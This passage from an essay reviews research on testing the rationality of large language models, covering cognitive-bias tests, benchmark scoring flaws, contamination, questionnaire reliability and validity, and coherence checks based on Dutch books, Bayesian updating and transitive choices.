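The earliest models mostly failed to understand the questions. GPT-1, for example, answered "a lot" when asked how many days a growing colony of bats would take to half fill a cave. The largest GPT-3 models understood the questions well enough to make the intuitive errors they were designed to provoke, and made them more often than people did. With ChatGPT, these errors almost disappeared.

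Even a low score can include answers that are right by coincidence. Nearly all of GPT-3-curie's correct answers were to problems like this example from the preprint *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022): if 7 people take 7 hours to tailor 7 jackets, how long do 4 people take to tailor 4 jackets? The weaker models tended to repeat whichever number appeared most often in a question, and here that number is 7, which happens to be the correct answer.

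ChatGPT-4's success is harder to dismiss. Part of it came from writing out the working, which it did in about 85% of its answers. But when Hagendorff and colleagues told it to give the shortest possible answer with no explanation, its accuracy fell only from 95% to 88%. The older GPT-3-davinci-003 solved none of the bat-and-ball problems without help, but it solved 78% when they put 30 solved examples before each question. The answer to every problem of this type is half the difference between the two stated amounts, so a model that has learned this rule doesn't need to recognize the trap. The rule for doubling problems is even simpler, because the answer is one day before the stated day. If lily pads double every day and cover a lake on day 48, they covered half of it on day 47. Seven examples raised the model's accuracy on these problems from 12% to 92%.

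ChatGPT may have learned such recipes in training, but the researchers could only speculate because OpenAI published little about how it trained the model. People can learn them too, and psychologists disagree about how much practice inflates human scores.

Recipes are a less convincing explanation for the results in the other half of the study, which used questions with a false assumption hidden in them. One asks which famous artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid, but the church is in Barcelona. In Hagendorff and colleagues' preprint, ChatGPT-4 caught the error in 88% of these questions, while people caught it in 26%. The questions had little in common except that each contained a mistake, so no single recipe would have answered them all.

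A model could still have learned to treat questions that look like tricks as tricks. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine recent models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, on genuine riddles and on plain questions written in the style of riddles. An invented example of a plain question is "I have four legs and I bark. What am I?", where the sensible answer is a dog. All nine models did worse on the plain questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually interpreted them literally, but each of the others gave them a clever interpretation more than a third of the time. On a test made up entirely of trick questions, this habit would look like careful reasoning.

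### A test battery for many kinds of rationality

Rationality involves much more than avoiding arithmetic traps. For *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected questionnaires, problems and games from six fields. They distinguish theoretical rationality, which concerns whether beliefs are reasonable, from practical rationality, which concerns decisions.

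| Field | Examples of tests | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | Questionnaires on self-reflection, control of emotions and enjoyment of thinking | Describing oneself as reflective, controlled and keen to think |
| Cognitive science | Cognitive Reflection Test, Wason's card task, logic problems, questionnaires on thinking style | Correct answers and a rational self-description |
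| Decision-making | Conjunction fallacy, framing effects, questionnaire on decision styles | Resisting biases and preferring a rational style |
| Economics | Overconfidence, attitudes to risk, sunk costs | Accurate confidence, caution and resisting biases |
| Game theory | Auctions, prisoner's dilemma, contributions to a common fund | Playing the strategy that theory prescribes |
| Collective rationality | Repeated games, group answers to factual questions | Good joint results and accurate group answers |

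The researchers tested 20 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek V2.5, three versions of Qwen2.5 and two of Llama 2. They later added some newer models for the cognitive science tests, including the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Newer models have since overtaken all of these. The human scores came from earlier publications, so the models were compared with different groups of people on different tests.

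The next table gives some of the cognitive science results, on a scale from 0 (least rational) to 1 (most rational).

| Test | People | o1 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 0.21 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Card task, abstract rules | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Card task, rules of obligation | 0.44 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
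| Finding patterns in letters | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Cause and effect | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Deduction | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Resisting the illusion of control | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average of all 17 scales | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Zhou and colleagues write that people outperform models at logical reasoning, by which they mean finding patterns, deduction and reasoning about causes. This is true of GPT-4o, but o1 and the two DeepSeek models beat people at finding patterns and reasoning about causes, and trailed them by only 0.05 in deduction.

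The illusion of control is the tendency to overestimate one's influence over events. Three of these four models showed it as strongly as the test allows, but the scale seems too short for this to be strong evidence of a weakness. Every model scored exactly 0, 0.5 or 1, which suggests that the scale has very few questions. The overall score is a plain average of the 17 scales, so this scale counts as much as the deduction test, which has 100 questions.

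Outside cognitive science, the stronger models resisted most of the decision-making biases better than people, but like people, they tended to rate themselves above average. They judged moral and health risks to be far more serious than people did, yet when asked on the questionnaire whether they would take various risks, they often gave less cautious answers than people.

Most models scored below the human level of 0.72 in game theory. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the games were too complex for them, but the scoring allows a different explanation. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They earn 40 points each if both cooperate and 25 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 50 and the other player gets 12. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, so the benchmark measures rationality by how often a player defects. The researchers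 made copies of the same model play each other. Two copies that cooperated would earn more points than two that defected, but they would get a rationality score of zero while the defectors got the maximum. Models trained to be agreeable may therefore score low because they cooperate too often. Almost all the models outscored people in the games that reward cooperation and coordination.

### How a high score can mislead

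A model may have seen the test before. Researchers call this contamination, and it can let a model recall an answer that a person would have to work out. Zhou and colleagues checked for it by changing names and numbers in three well-known tests. In one problem, lily pads covered the lake in 24 days instead of 48. GPT-4o scored 0.882 on both the original and the altered questions, DeepSeek V2.5 fell from 0.647 to 0.588, and one small model improved. Zhou and colleagues concluded that contamination had little effect.

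This check rules out less than it seems to. The published scores are all multiples of one seventeenth, so the test probably had 17 questions, and DeepSeek V2.5 lost only one of them. More importantly, a model that has learned to subtract one day will get 23 from 24 as easily as 47 from 48. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which a new Cognitive Reflection Test item must invite an obvious wrong answer, have a single correct answer that reflection can reach, and differ substantively from published items. The altered lily-pad problem does not meet the last condition. When Avena and colleagues changed the whole story of their probability problems, the models' scores fell.

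Contamination works differently on questionnaires because they have no correct answers to memorise. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used questionnaires. The models could accurately recall items, apply the scoring rules, and adjust their answers to reach a target score, so their scores may not reflect the traits the questionnaires are meant to measure.

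A tendency to agree can also distort the results. In the systematic review *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) report that models often affirm both an item and its reverse-keyed counterpart, and that some consistently prefer high or low ratings. A possible example comes from a questionnaire in *Rationality Check!* that asks separately how much respondents rely on reason and on intuition. GPT-4o and the larger Qwen models rated themselves as much more rational than people rate themselves, but also as more intuitive. Agreeing with most statements would produce this pattern, although a respondent could also value both. On a different questionnaire, about decision styles, most of the models scored as less intuitive than people, even though two measures of the same trait should agree.

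Fine-tuning can make answers that flatter the model more likely, because people reward a chatbot for sounding sensible and pleasant. According to Ye and colleagues' review, models' answers to personality tests skew towards favourable traits and leave out less respectable values, such as hedonism, that show up under indirect questioning. This is a serious problem for rationality tests that rely on self-description. Qwen2.5-32B's self-rating for rational thinking was a perfect 1.00, compared with a human average of 0.60, but it scored only 0.33 on the abstract card task and 0.44 on cause and effect. Zhou and colleagues also tested a version of this model further trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Its self-rating was lower, at 0.69, but its scores on the same two tests were higher, at 1.00 and 0.69.

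Finally, an average score can hide contradictions. Suppose a test contains 100 true statements and their 100 negations, each to be marked true or false. A model and a person both answer 80 pairs correctly. On the remaining 20 pairs, the model marks both statements true, while the person firmly believes the false statement and rejects the true one. The model scores 90% and the person 80%, although only the model contradicts itself.

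| Respondent | Pairs with both answers right | Pairs with one right | Pairs with both wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 80 | 20 | 0 | 90% |
| Person | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80% |

The model wins by ten points, and it owes all ten to contradicting itself. In general, if $c$ is the share of pairs with contradictory answers and $w$ the share with both answers wrong, the score is

$$1 - \frac{c}{2} - w.$$

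If a test includes both a statement and its negation in every pair, a score of 90% is compatible with contradictions in anywhere from none to 20% of the pairs. Most tests include only one statement from each pair, so the score puts no limit on the number of contradictions. A respondent could answer every question correctly and still agree with every negation if asked.

### Whether the measurements hold steady

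Ye and colleagues found that studies disagree about reliability, partly because they measure different kinds of reliability. Models often reach an internal consistency above 0.8 on personality tests with fixed answer choices, which would be good for a human questionnaire. But different versions of the same test often give different results, because rewording a question or reordering the options can shift the answers. A model may therefore answer each version consistently and still get different results.

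The usual test statistics were also designed for groups of people whose answers vary. To get similar variation from one model, some researchers give it hundreds of personas and treat it as a population. Others treat it as an individual and repeat or alter the test. Even if the personas' answers fit together well, the model's own answers may change when the test is repeated or altered.

*R.U.Psycho?* (Schelb, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) presents software for running such tests reproducibly and shows that a model's score can depend too much on how the test is presented to be trusted. In one experiment, the researchers gave models the Beck Depression Inventory, which has 21 questions with four options each, and asked them to answer as people with various names. With the options in their normal order, Qwen's score was in the normal range, GPT-4o mini's indicated a mild mood disturbance and Llama's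 indicated moderate depression. When the researchers reversed the order of the options and adjusted the scoring to match, the scores of GPT-4o mini and Llama fell significantly, into different categories of severity, while Qwen's rose slightly.

Another experiment used the trolley problem, in which diverting a runaway trolley saves several people but kills one. The models judged whether diverting it was morally permissible, chose whether to divert it, and faced the same choice in an equivalent story about an aeroplane. The table shows how often they approved of acting or chose to act.

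| Model | Permissible to divert | Diverts the trolley | Diverts the aeroplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 100% | 75.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Aya-23 35B | 2.8% | 30.4% | 100% |

Schelb and colleagues call only the first two models consistent. A difference between columns is not always a fault, since someone can think an act permissible and still decline to do it. But Qwen 2.5 7B always did what it usually judged to be wrong, and Qwen 2.5 72B acted every time in one story and less than half the time in the other. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen was fully consistent, although it is smaller than the 72B.

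A model's score can also depend on the language of the test. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* reports on tests of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English, Hebrew and Russian. On the card task, the models were significantly more accurate than a human control group in eight of the nine combinations of model and language. The exception was ChatGPT in Russian, which showed something like the human tendency to look for confirmation. This exception fits Sundaram and Alwar's idea better than their own Spanish run did, because the model lost its advantage over people in one language.

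### Whether the tests measure the same thing

Even a perfectly consistent test may measure the wrong thing. *AI Psychometrics* examined this with a questionnaire about shopping on Amazon. Its 13 items cover how useful product recommendations are, how easy they are to use, and whether the respondent intends to keep buying. Researchers gave it to 248 people and ran it 500 times each on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3.

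The study tested five hypotheses. The first four were that the models' answers would have convergent, discriminant, predictive and external validity, and the fifth was that better models would do better on these measures. The study concluded that the results supported all five, except that LLaMA-2 failed on convergent validity. Its answers about buying intentions had an internal consistency of 0.41, below the usual minimum of 0.70.

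The result for external validity looks less secure. The study counts a model as matching people if usefulness and ease of use both have a positive, statistically significant effect on the intention to buy, but comparing the sizes of the effects leads to a different conclusion.

| Measure | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | LLaMA-2 | LLaMA-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of usefulness on intention | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
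| Effect of ease of use on intention | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Variation in intention explained | 59.9% | 18.4% | 44.3% | 19.7% | 37.3% |

Ease of use mattered about three times as much as usefulness for people, but usefulness mattered more for all four models. A shop that relied on the models to learn what its customers cared about would have wrongly prioritized usefulness. The newer models explained more of the variation in buying intentions than their predecessors, but they also ranked the two factors in the wrong order.

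The method may also have made the answers look more coherent than they were. The models' answers hardly varied, even at different temperatures, so the researchers started each run with a random answer to a random question. They showed the model all its earlier answers before each new question. Language models are good at continuing patterns, so a model that starts with a 6 for usefulness may well keep giving sixes. GPT-4o's internal consistency for usefulness was 0.96, well above the human figure of 0.83. Either a clear grasp of usefulness or simple pattern-matching could explain that result.

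Studies of personality and values have found larger differences. Ye and colleagues describe studies in which the models' answers did not separate into the five personality traits that psychologists find in people, and others in which key factors of a six-trait test seemed to be missing. They compare the problem to using a questionnaire from one culture in another without first checking that its concepts mean the same thing there. Reasoning tests have a similar problem. In one study that Ye and colleagues review, leading models such as o3 matched human accuracy on abstract puzzles but often relied on shortcuts the designers had not intended.

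### The case for and against human tests

*AI Psychometrics* argues that a model trained on people's opinions, emotions and explanations should pick up the psychological patterns in them, so tests designed to find those patterns in people are a sensible way to look for them in models. Supporters of human tests also point out that nobody can work out how a large model will behave by reading its billions of parameters, while psychology has a century's experience of studying the human mind, another opaque system, from the outside. Hagendorff and colleagues used this approach to find the rise and sudden fall of human-like errors, which a test that only counted correct answers would have missed. Ye and colleagues defend a modest version of the approach, in which a "trait" is only a regular pattern in a model's answers and implies nothing about an inner life.

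Critics of giving human tests to AI object to what people infer from the scores. *Position* (2025), which argues that researchers should stop evaluating AI with these tests, calls it an "ontological error" to interpret a model's results as evidence of human-like traits. Psychologists calibrate a test to a particular population, and a score is meaningful only within that population unless somebody shows otherwise. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) raised a related concern. Developers can work out a general solution to each type of task in a human intelligence test and write it into a program, as Thomas Evans did in the 1960s for geometric analogies. The program's passing score then reflects the programmer's intelligence rather than its own. The paper proposes testing how well a system acquires new skills, not which skills it already has.

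The Cognitive Reflection Test illustrates the opponents' point well. In people, it helps to predict unbiased decision-making and general cognitive ability. But all six of the newer models that Zhou and colleagues compared got full marks on it, while their scores on the abstract card task ranged from 0.33 to 1.00. A test on which every model gets full marks can't predict which ones will do well at anything else. Still, across their original 20 models, Zhou and colleagues found mostly positive correlations between scores in different fields, and a strong one between theoretical and practical rationality. Larger models tended to do better overall, which may explain much of this.

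The objection is strongest against questionnaires. In the bat-and-ball problem, 5 cents is the correct answer whoever gives it, and a model that reliably solves new problems has a real ability, however it acquired that ability. When a model agrees that it enjoys hard thinking or controls its emotions, there is no comparable fact to check the answer against, so the answer is evidence only if it predicts something the model does. The PEUBI falls between these two kinds of test because respondents report their beliefs about matters of fact.

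It is hard to compare models fairly with people, even on questions with objectively right or wrong answers. People averaged 21% on the Cognitive Reflection Test in *Rationality Check!* and 38% on the new problems in Hagendorff and colleagues' study, so a model that scored 30% would beat the human average in the first and fall below it in the second. People also get tired, as Zhou and colleagues point out, and models may refuse questions that people would answer. The standard for a correct answer may also be unfair to both people and models. Hagendorff and colleagues note in their preprint that their questions were deliberately misleading, and that overlooking a small mistake can make conversation easier. Someone who asks about the Sagrada Família and mistakenly places it in Madrid may only want the architect's name.

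Tests built for machines are not yet an established alternative to human tests. Ye and colleagues report that some attempts to find the basic abilities behind models' scores produced one general factor, while another produced three. Attempts to map models' values have also disagreed, and the results may depend on which models and tasks the researchers chose. A test that only machines take also could not show whether their rationality is "unlike what humans possess", because that requires a comparison with people.

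## Probabilities and choices tested for coherence

Researchers can also test a model without an answer key or a human average. They ask several questions whose answers constrain one another and check whether the model's answers respect the constraint. The test has no right answers that could leak into the training text. But it measures only coherence, so a model can pass with false answers.

### How a Dutch book works

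Probability theory starts from three axioms. No probability is negative, a certain event has a probability of 1, and if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one of them does is the sum of their separate probabilities. A statement and its negation cannot both be true, and one of them must be, so

$$P(p) + P(\neg p) = 1.$$

A bookmaker can profit from anyone whose probabilities for an event and its opposite don't add up to 1. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.60 and no rain 0.55, and will buy or sell bets at those prices. The bookmaker sells it one ticket for 0.60 that pays 1 if it rains, and another for 0.55 that pays 1 if it doesn't. The model pays 1.15 and gets back 1, so it loses 0.15 whether or not it rains. If the probabilities were 0.40 and 0.45, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from the model for 0.85 and collect 1. A set of bets that guarantees one side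 a loss is called a Dutch book.

A person who thinks rain is 60% likely should be willing to stake 6 euros to win 4. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) uses this link between belief and betting to argue that language models are open to Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss. It reports that ChatGPT was open to them because it failed to recognise that some sentences were equivalent.

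The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is open to a Dutch book if, and only if, it breaks the axioms. Searching for a Dutch book is therefore a complete test of coherence for the events in question. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence by the largest profit that a bookmaker could guarantee per unit staked:

$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\ \min_j\ \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i).$$

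Here $p_i$ is the model's probability for event $i$, $b_i$ is the stake on that event (negative for a bet against it), and $M_{ij}$ is 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The bookmaker chooses the stakes that maximize his profit in the worst outcome. In the rain example he stakes half a unit against each event and makes 0.075. That is also the smallest change that would make the probabilities coherent, because lowering each by 0.075 gives 0.525 and 0.475, which add up to 1.

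This measure can detect problems that comparing each statement with its negation would miss. In one of Andrews and Sarkar's examples, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a share's return would fall in one range, 0.3833 that it would fall in the next range up, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either. The first two add up to only 0.7833. A bookmaker who splits his stake equally between the three events makes about 0.011 per unit, although no two of the answers conflict by themselves.

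### Whether a sure loss is irrational

Philosophers disagree about what a Dutch book proves. Defenders of the argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926, treat the lost money as a sign of a fault in the bettor's opinions. The two rain tickets are together worth exactly 1, because one of them must pay out. Someone who values them separately at a total of 1.15 has put two values on the same thing, even if he never bets.

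Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that agreeing to a price for each ticket alone does not commit anyone to the combined price for both. A woman who has just paid 0.60 for the first ticket can consider what she already owns and refuse to pay 0.55 for the second. Other critics say the argument gives her a practical reason to obey the axioms but does not show whether her beliefs are reasonable. If she never gambles, her incoherent beliefs about rain may do her no harm. Both objections apply to some extent to language models, which own no money and often answer related questions in separate conversations.

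Another argument for coherence is based on accuracy rather than betting. The Brier score measures a forecast's error by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If it rains, the squared errors add up to $0.40^2 + 0.55^2 = 0.4625$ for the original forecast and $0.475^2 + 0.475^2 \approx 0.4513$ for the repaired one. If it stays dry, the totals are 0.5625 and 0.5513, so the repaired forecast is better in either case. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, extends an earlier theorem to show that moving any incoherent set of probabilities to the nearest coherent set lowers the Brier score whatever happens.

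Coherent forecasters are not necessarily more accurate than incoherent ones. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.05 and no rain a probability of 0.95 is coherent, but if it rains, her squared errors add up to 1.805.

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) recommends giving a model one fixed role, such as weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should be consistent.

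### Ten questions about each item

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested the negation rule on Jev, the decision model that committed the conjunction fallacy in about half of its responses to Imperatrice and colleagues' scenarios. Other programs may act directly on Jev's probabilities. Li and colleagues compared Jev with Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model whose step-by-step reasoning was switched off.

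The researchers used 160 items, each with three labels of which exactly one applies. In 100 items, the model had to decide whether one sentence proves another, contradicts it or leaves it open. In the other 60, it had to decide whether passages from a medical paper support a positive, negative or inconclusive answer to a research question. For each label, they asked the model whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. A tenth question asked which label was right.

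They obtained Qwen's probabilities both by reading off the probability of "yes" as the model's next token and by asking the model to write down a probability. The table compares the answers on the 480 pairs of a statement and its negation.

| Measure | Jev | Qwen, next token | Qwen, written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the pair's sum and 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average sum of the pair | 1.05 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
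| Pairs with a gap above 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Pairs with both above 0.5 | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with both below 0.5 | 1 | 196 | 10 |

A bookmaker's guaranteed profit on a pair would be half the gap, or about 3 cents per dollar staked against Jev and 15 cents per dollar against Qwen's next-token probabilities.

Jev came closest to satisfying the rule, but its errors were too large to be chance variation. Li and colleagues asked it every question twice and estimated that chance alone would produce an average gap of 0.013. Its errors were mostly in uncertain cases, with an average gap of 0.142 when its answer about a label was close to 0.5 and 0.018 when it was close to 0 or 1.

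Qwen's next-token probabilities were much less coherent. For the label meaning that one sentence proves the other, the average probability was 0.11 that it applied and 0.42 that it did not, although the two should sum to 1. The word "not", which Sundaram and Alwar would probably blame, can't be the whole explanation, because the average gap rose to 0.343 when the question named the other two labels instead. Qwen's written probabilities also erred in the opposite direction from its next-token probabilities, so some of the incoherence comes from how the researchers extracted a number from the model.

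When asked about the three labels separately, Jev gave probabilities that added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. According to a theory by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, people tend to make a similar mistake. People's estimates for a statement and its negation add up to about 1, but their estimates for three or more competing possibilities add up to more. Qwen's next-token probabilities for the three labels added up to 0.71. In this respect Jev's incoherence, unlike Qwen's, looks human, though no people answered these questions. The theory also predicts that people find "not X" more likely when the question lists the alternatives to X, but neither model did this.

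These results may not apply to larger models. Li and colleagues cite Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), who compared GPT-5 with people and found that GPT-5's probabilities followed the negation rule almost perfectly. They also point out that a system could pass every check by giving each label a probability of 1/3 and its negation 2/3 for every item. Jev's probabilities were at least more informative than that, because the label it rated most likely was correct 64% of the time.

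### Forecasts of share prices

Andrews and Sarkar's own experiment used more complicated sets of events. They gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a share, usually without naming the company, and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events, such as "in the lowest range" or "in either of the two middle ranges". They asked each question in a separate conversation, as different users would. The experiment covered 100 combinations of a share and a date.

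The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and none was fully coherent. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, so the models would look much alike if judged on accuracy alone. The more coherent models were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some of the newer models may have learned about the dates in question during training, which could have improved their accuracy.

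Andrews and Sarkar then tried to disturb GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts by adding a note from the person asking. Most of the notes made its probabilities significantly less coherent, including "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a remark that the person's phone battery was at 70%. One of the most disruptive notes was an admittedly uninformed guess that the probability was around 70%. Some irrelevant notes increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold. More useful information also increased incoherence, whether it was the company's name, a news headline or instructions on how to make the forecast.

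This is good evidence that small changes upset a model's rationality, because the probabilities were nearly coherent until coffee was mentioned. But the absolute effect was modest. Ten times GPT-OSS-120B's usual figure is about 0.02, only a tenth of what a bookmaker could make from Mistral Small 3.2 without any distraction. Sundaram and Alwar's analogy of a pencil falling all the way to the table suggests a larger loss of coherence than this.

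Random variation does not explain GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence. The model gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time, and averaging the runs reduced the incoherence only a little. Asking about all 14 events in one conversation reduced it almost to zero, so the model could evidently produce coherent probabilities when it saw all the events at once.

The researchers also asked for forecasts of a single day's return 2, 5 and 10 years later. The guaranteed profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, and they could calculate it without waiting for the actual returns.

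### Updating on new evidence

Probabilities should also change in the right way when evidence arrives. Suppose that a bag contains either three red balls and one white, or one red and three white, and that a model considers the two equally likely. Somebody then draws a red ball. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the bag is the mostly red one should become

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.75}{0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.5 \times 0.25} = 0.75.$$

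If the model accepts all of these figures but answers 0.60, it has made too small a change by its own standards.

In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) tried several methods of getting models to take account of evidence and measured how far the models departed from Bayesian updates. Some methods produced nearly exact Bayesian updates, while others seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often led to better performance on later tasks than exact calculation. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' assumptions about the world were wrong.

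For example, suppose that both bags actually contain two red balls and two white. A red ball is then no evidence of which bag it came from, so the probability should stay at 0.50. A model that wrongly assumes the bags differ will move to 0.75 if it applies Bayes' rule correctly. A model with the same assumptions that moves only to 0.60 ends up closer to the right answer. A departure from Bayes' rule is still incoherent by the model's own figures, but correcting it without correcting the assumptions may make the answers worse.

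Larger models seem to update more consistently. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found a correlation of 0.906 between a model's consistency with Bayes' rule and the logarithm of its parameter count. But *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models from several families and release years, working without step-by-step reasoning, did not update accurately in either of two test environments. Their probabilities were not reliably consistent with one another, and the faulty updates made them substantially worse at choosing which experiment to run next.

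A model that updates its probabilities well may still use them poorly. In *BayesBench*, Samanta (2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The larger ones accumulated evidence better, but this did not reliably improve their predictions. A model could also state coherent probabilities and then act inconsistently with them. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) therefore tests separately whether actions fit beliefs, and notes that a decision-maker can sincerely hold beliefs that are not fully coherent.

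*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) offers a rare comparison with people by repeating a 2019 experiment on how they combine evidence with assumptions about gender, using a scenario about doctors and nurses. GPT-4o and a second model came close to the Bayesian answers, as people had, but the order of the questions affected the models more. This combination of human-like answers and greater sensitivity to presentation is close to what Sundaram and Alwar proposed. However, the study used only one scenario, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

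### Transitive choices

Preferences can be incoherent together even if no single preference is wrong. The best-known rule is transitivity, which says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. A man who instead prefers C to A can lose money much as the victim of a Dutch book does. If he starts with C, he will pay a penny to exchange it for B, another to exchange B for A, and a third to exchange A for C. He then has C again and has lost three pennies.

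Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, looked for such cycles in ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. Half were base models, trained only to continue text, and half were chat or instruct versions, trained further to answer users. The researchers used five sets of five gambles from experiments on people. One set, which Tversky published in 1969, runs from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. A person may choose the larger prize between neighbouring gambles, because their chances are similar, but the better chance between the first and last, because that difference is harder to ignore. Together, these choices form a cycle.

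Each model chose between every pair of gambles in a set. The pairs appeared in both orders, with the chances and prizes written in six ways, and each version was run ten times, for 60,000 choices in all.

A few inconsistent choices would not prove that a model's preferences are intransitive, because its choices vary between runs. If a model chose at random between each pair of three gambles, its choices would form a cycle a quarter of the time. Song and colleagues therefore applied transitivity to the probabilities of choosing each gamble, in two different ways. Let $P_{AB}$ be the probability that the model chooses A over B. The first rule, weak stochastic transitivity, concerns majorities:

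$$\text{if } P_{AB} \ge \tfrac12 \text{ and } P_{BC} \ge \tfrac12, \text{ then } P_{AC} \ge \tfrac12.$$

The second rule, the mixture model, allows the model to change its ranking from one choice to the next, provided that each ranking is transitive. For five gambles, this requires

$$P_{AB} + P_{BC} - P_{AC} \le 1.$$

Suppose a model chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 60% of the time. It satisfies the majority rule but not the mixture rule, because $0.9 + 0.9 - 0.6 = 1.2$, which is more than 1. If it ranks A above B and B above C 90% of the time each, it must do both at least 80% of the time, so it should choose A over C at least that often.

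Conversely, a model that switches equally between the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B satisfies the mixture rule, but it chooses A over B two times in three, B over C two times in three, and A over C only one time in three.

Song and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor to decide whether the data broke a rule. This is the probability of the observed choices if the rule holds, divided by their probability if the model's choice probabilities could take any values. They counted a value above 3.16 as substantial evidence for transitivity and a value below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it. Anything in between was inconclusive, so an occasional odd choice could not count as a violation.

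They calculated 600 Bayes factors and found only 11 violations, ten of the mixture rule and one of the majority rule. All 11 came from chat or instruct versions, including seven from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct. Six occurred when the question gave the chances as percentages and the prizes with a dollar sign. Notation may therefore matter, but violations were rare in every format.

Song and colleagues suggest that the additional training may have made the chat and instruct versions more variable. However, the base models may have passed without considering the chances or the prizes. The researchers combined the two orders in which they presented each pair of gambles, so a model that always picked the first gamble would appear to choose each one half the time and would satisfy both rules. Such a model would also fit the mixture rule better than the majority rule, as the base models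 consistently did. This is an inference, but one base model's unrestricted output supports it. The model chose gamble 1, then gamble 2, then neither, and then wrote that it did not know what to choose. The researchers restricted later answers to a single token.

*Revealed Rationality* reviews earlier experiments on choices but contains none of its own. In one, Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong (2023) gave GPT-3.5 a series of budgets to spend on two goods at varying prices. A shopper contradicts herself if she buys basket X when she could have afforded basket Y, and later buys Y when X would have been cheaper. GPT-3.5's average consistency score was above 0.997, meaning that shrinking the budgets in the comparisons by about 0.3% would remove its contradictions. It scored higher than people in similar experiments. Andrews adds that the test would be harder with more goods and more budgets, and that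 Wen (2025) found much less consistency when the instructions gave a model a specialised role, such as economist.

GPT-3.5 was also one of the chatbots in Sundaram and Alwar's study, where it apparently rejected both a statement and its negation on seven items about pseudoscience. Yet its purchasing choices were almost perfectly coherent. These results look more like several separate abilities than a single rationality that is unstable.

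### Coherence as a training objective

A coherence test needs no answer key, so developers can generate as many questions as they like and use the results to train a model. Andrews proposes penalising a model during training by the profit a bookmaker could guarantee from its answers. Dragonevskiy tried a version of this on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

He first argues that ordinary training can cause incoherence. Half of the training text might come from an author who asserts $p$ and half from an author who denies it, and the two might tend to write in different styles. A perfect predictor of this text would use the style of a question to estimate which author it is imitating. If 70% of the text in one style comes from the first author and 70% of the text in the other comes from the second, the model will give $p$ a probability of 0.70 in the first style and 0.30 in the second.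 A bookmaker could buy a bet on $p$ for 0.30, sell the same bet for 0.70, and keep 0.40 whether or not $p$ is true. Adding more text of the same kind would not remove this incoherence.

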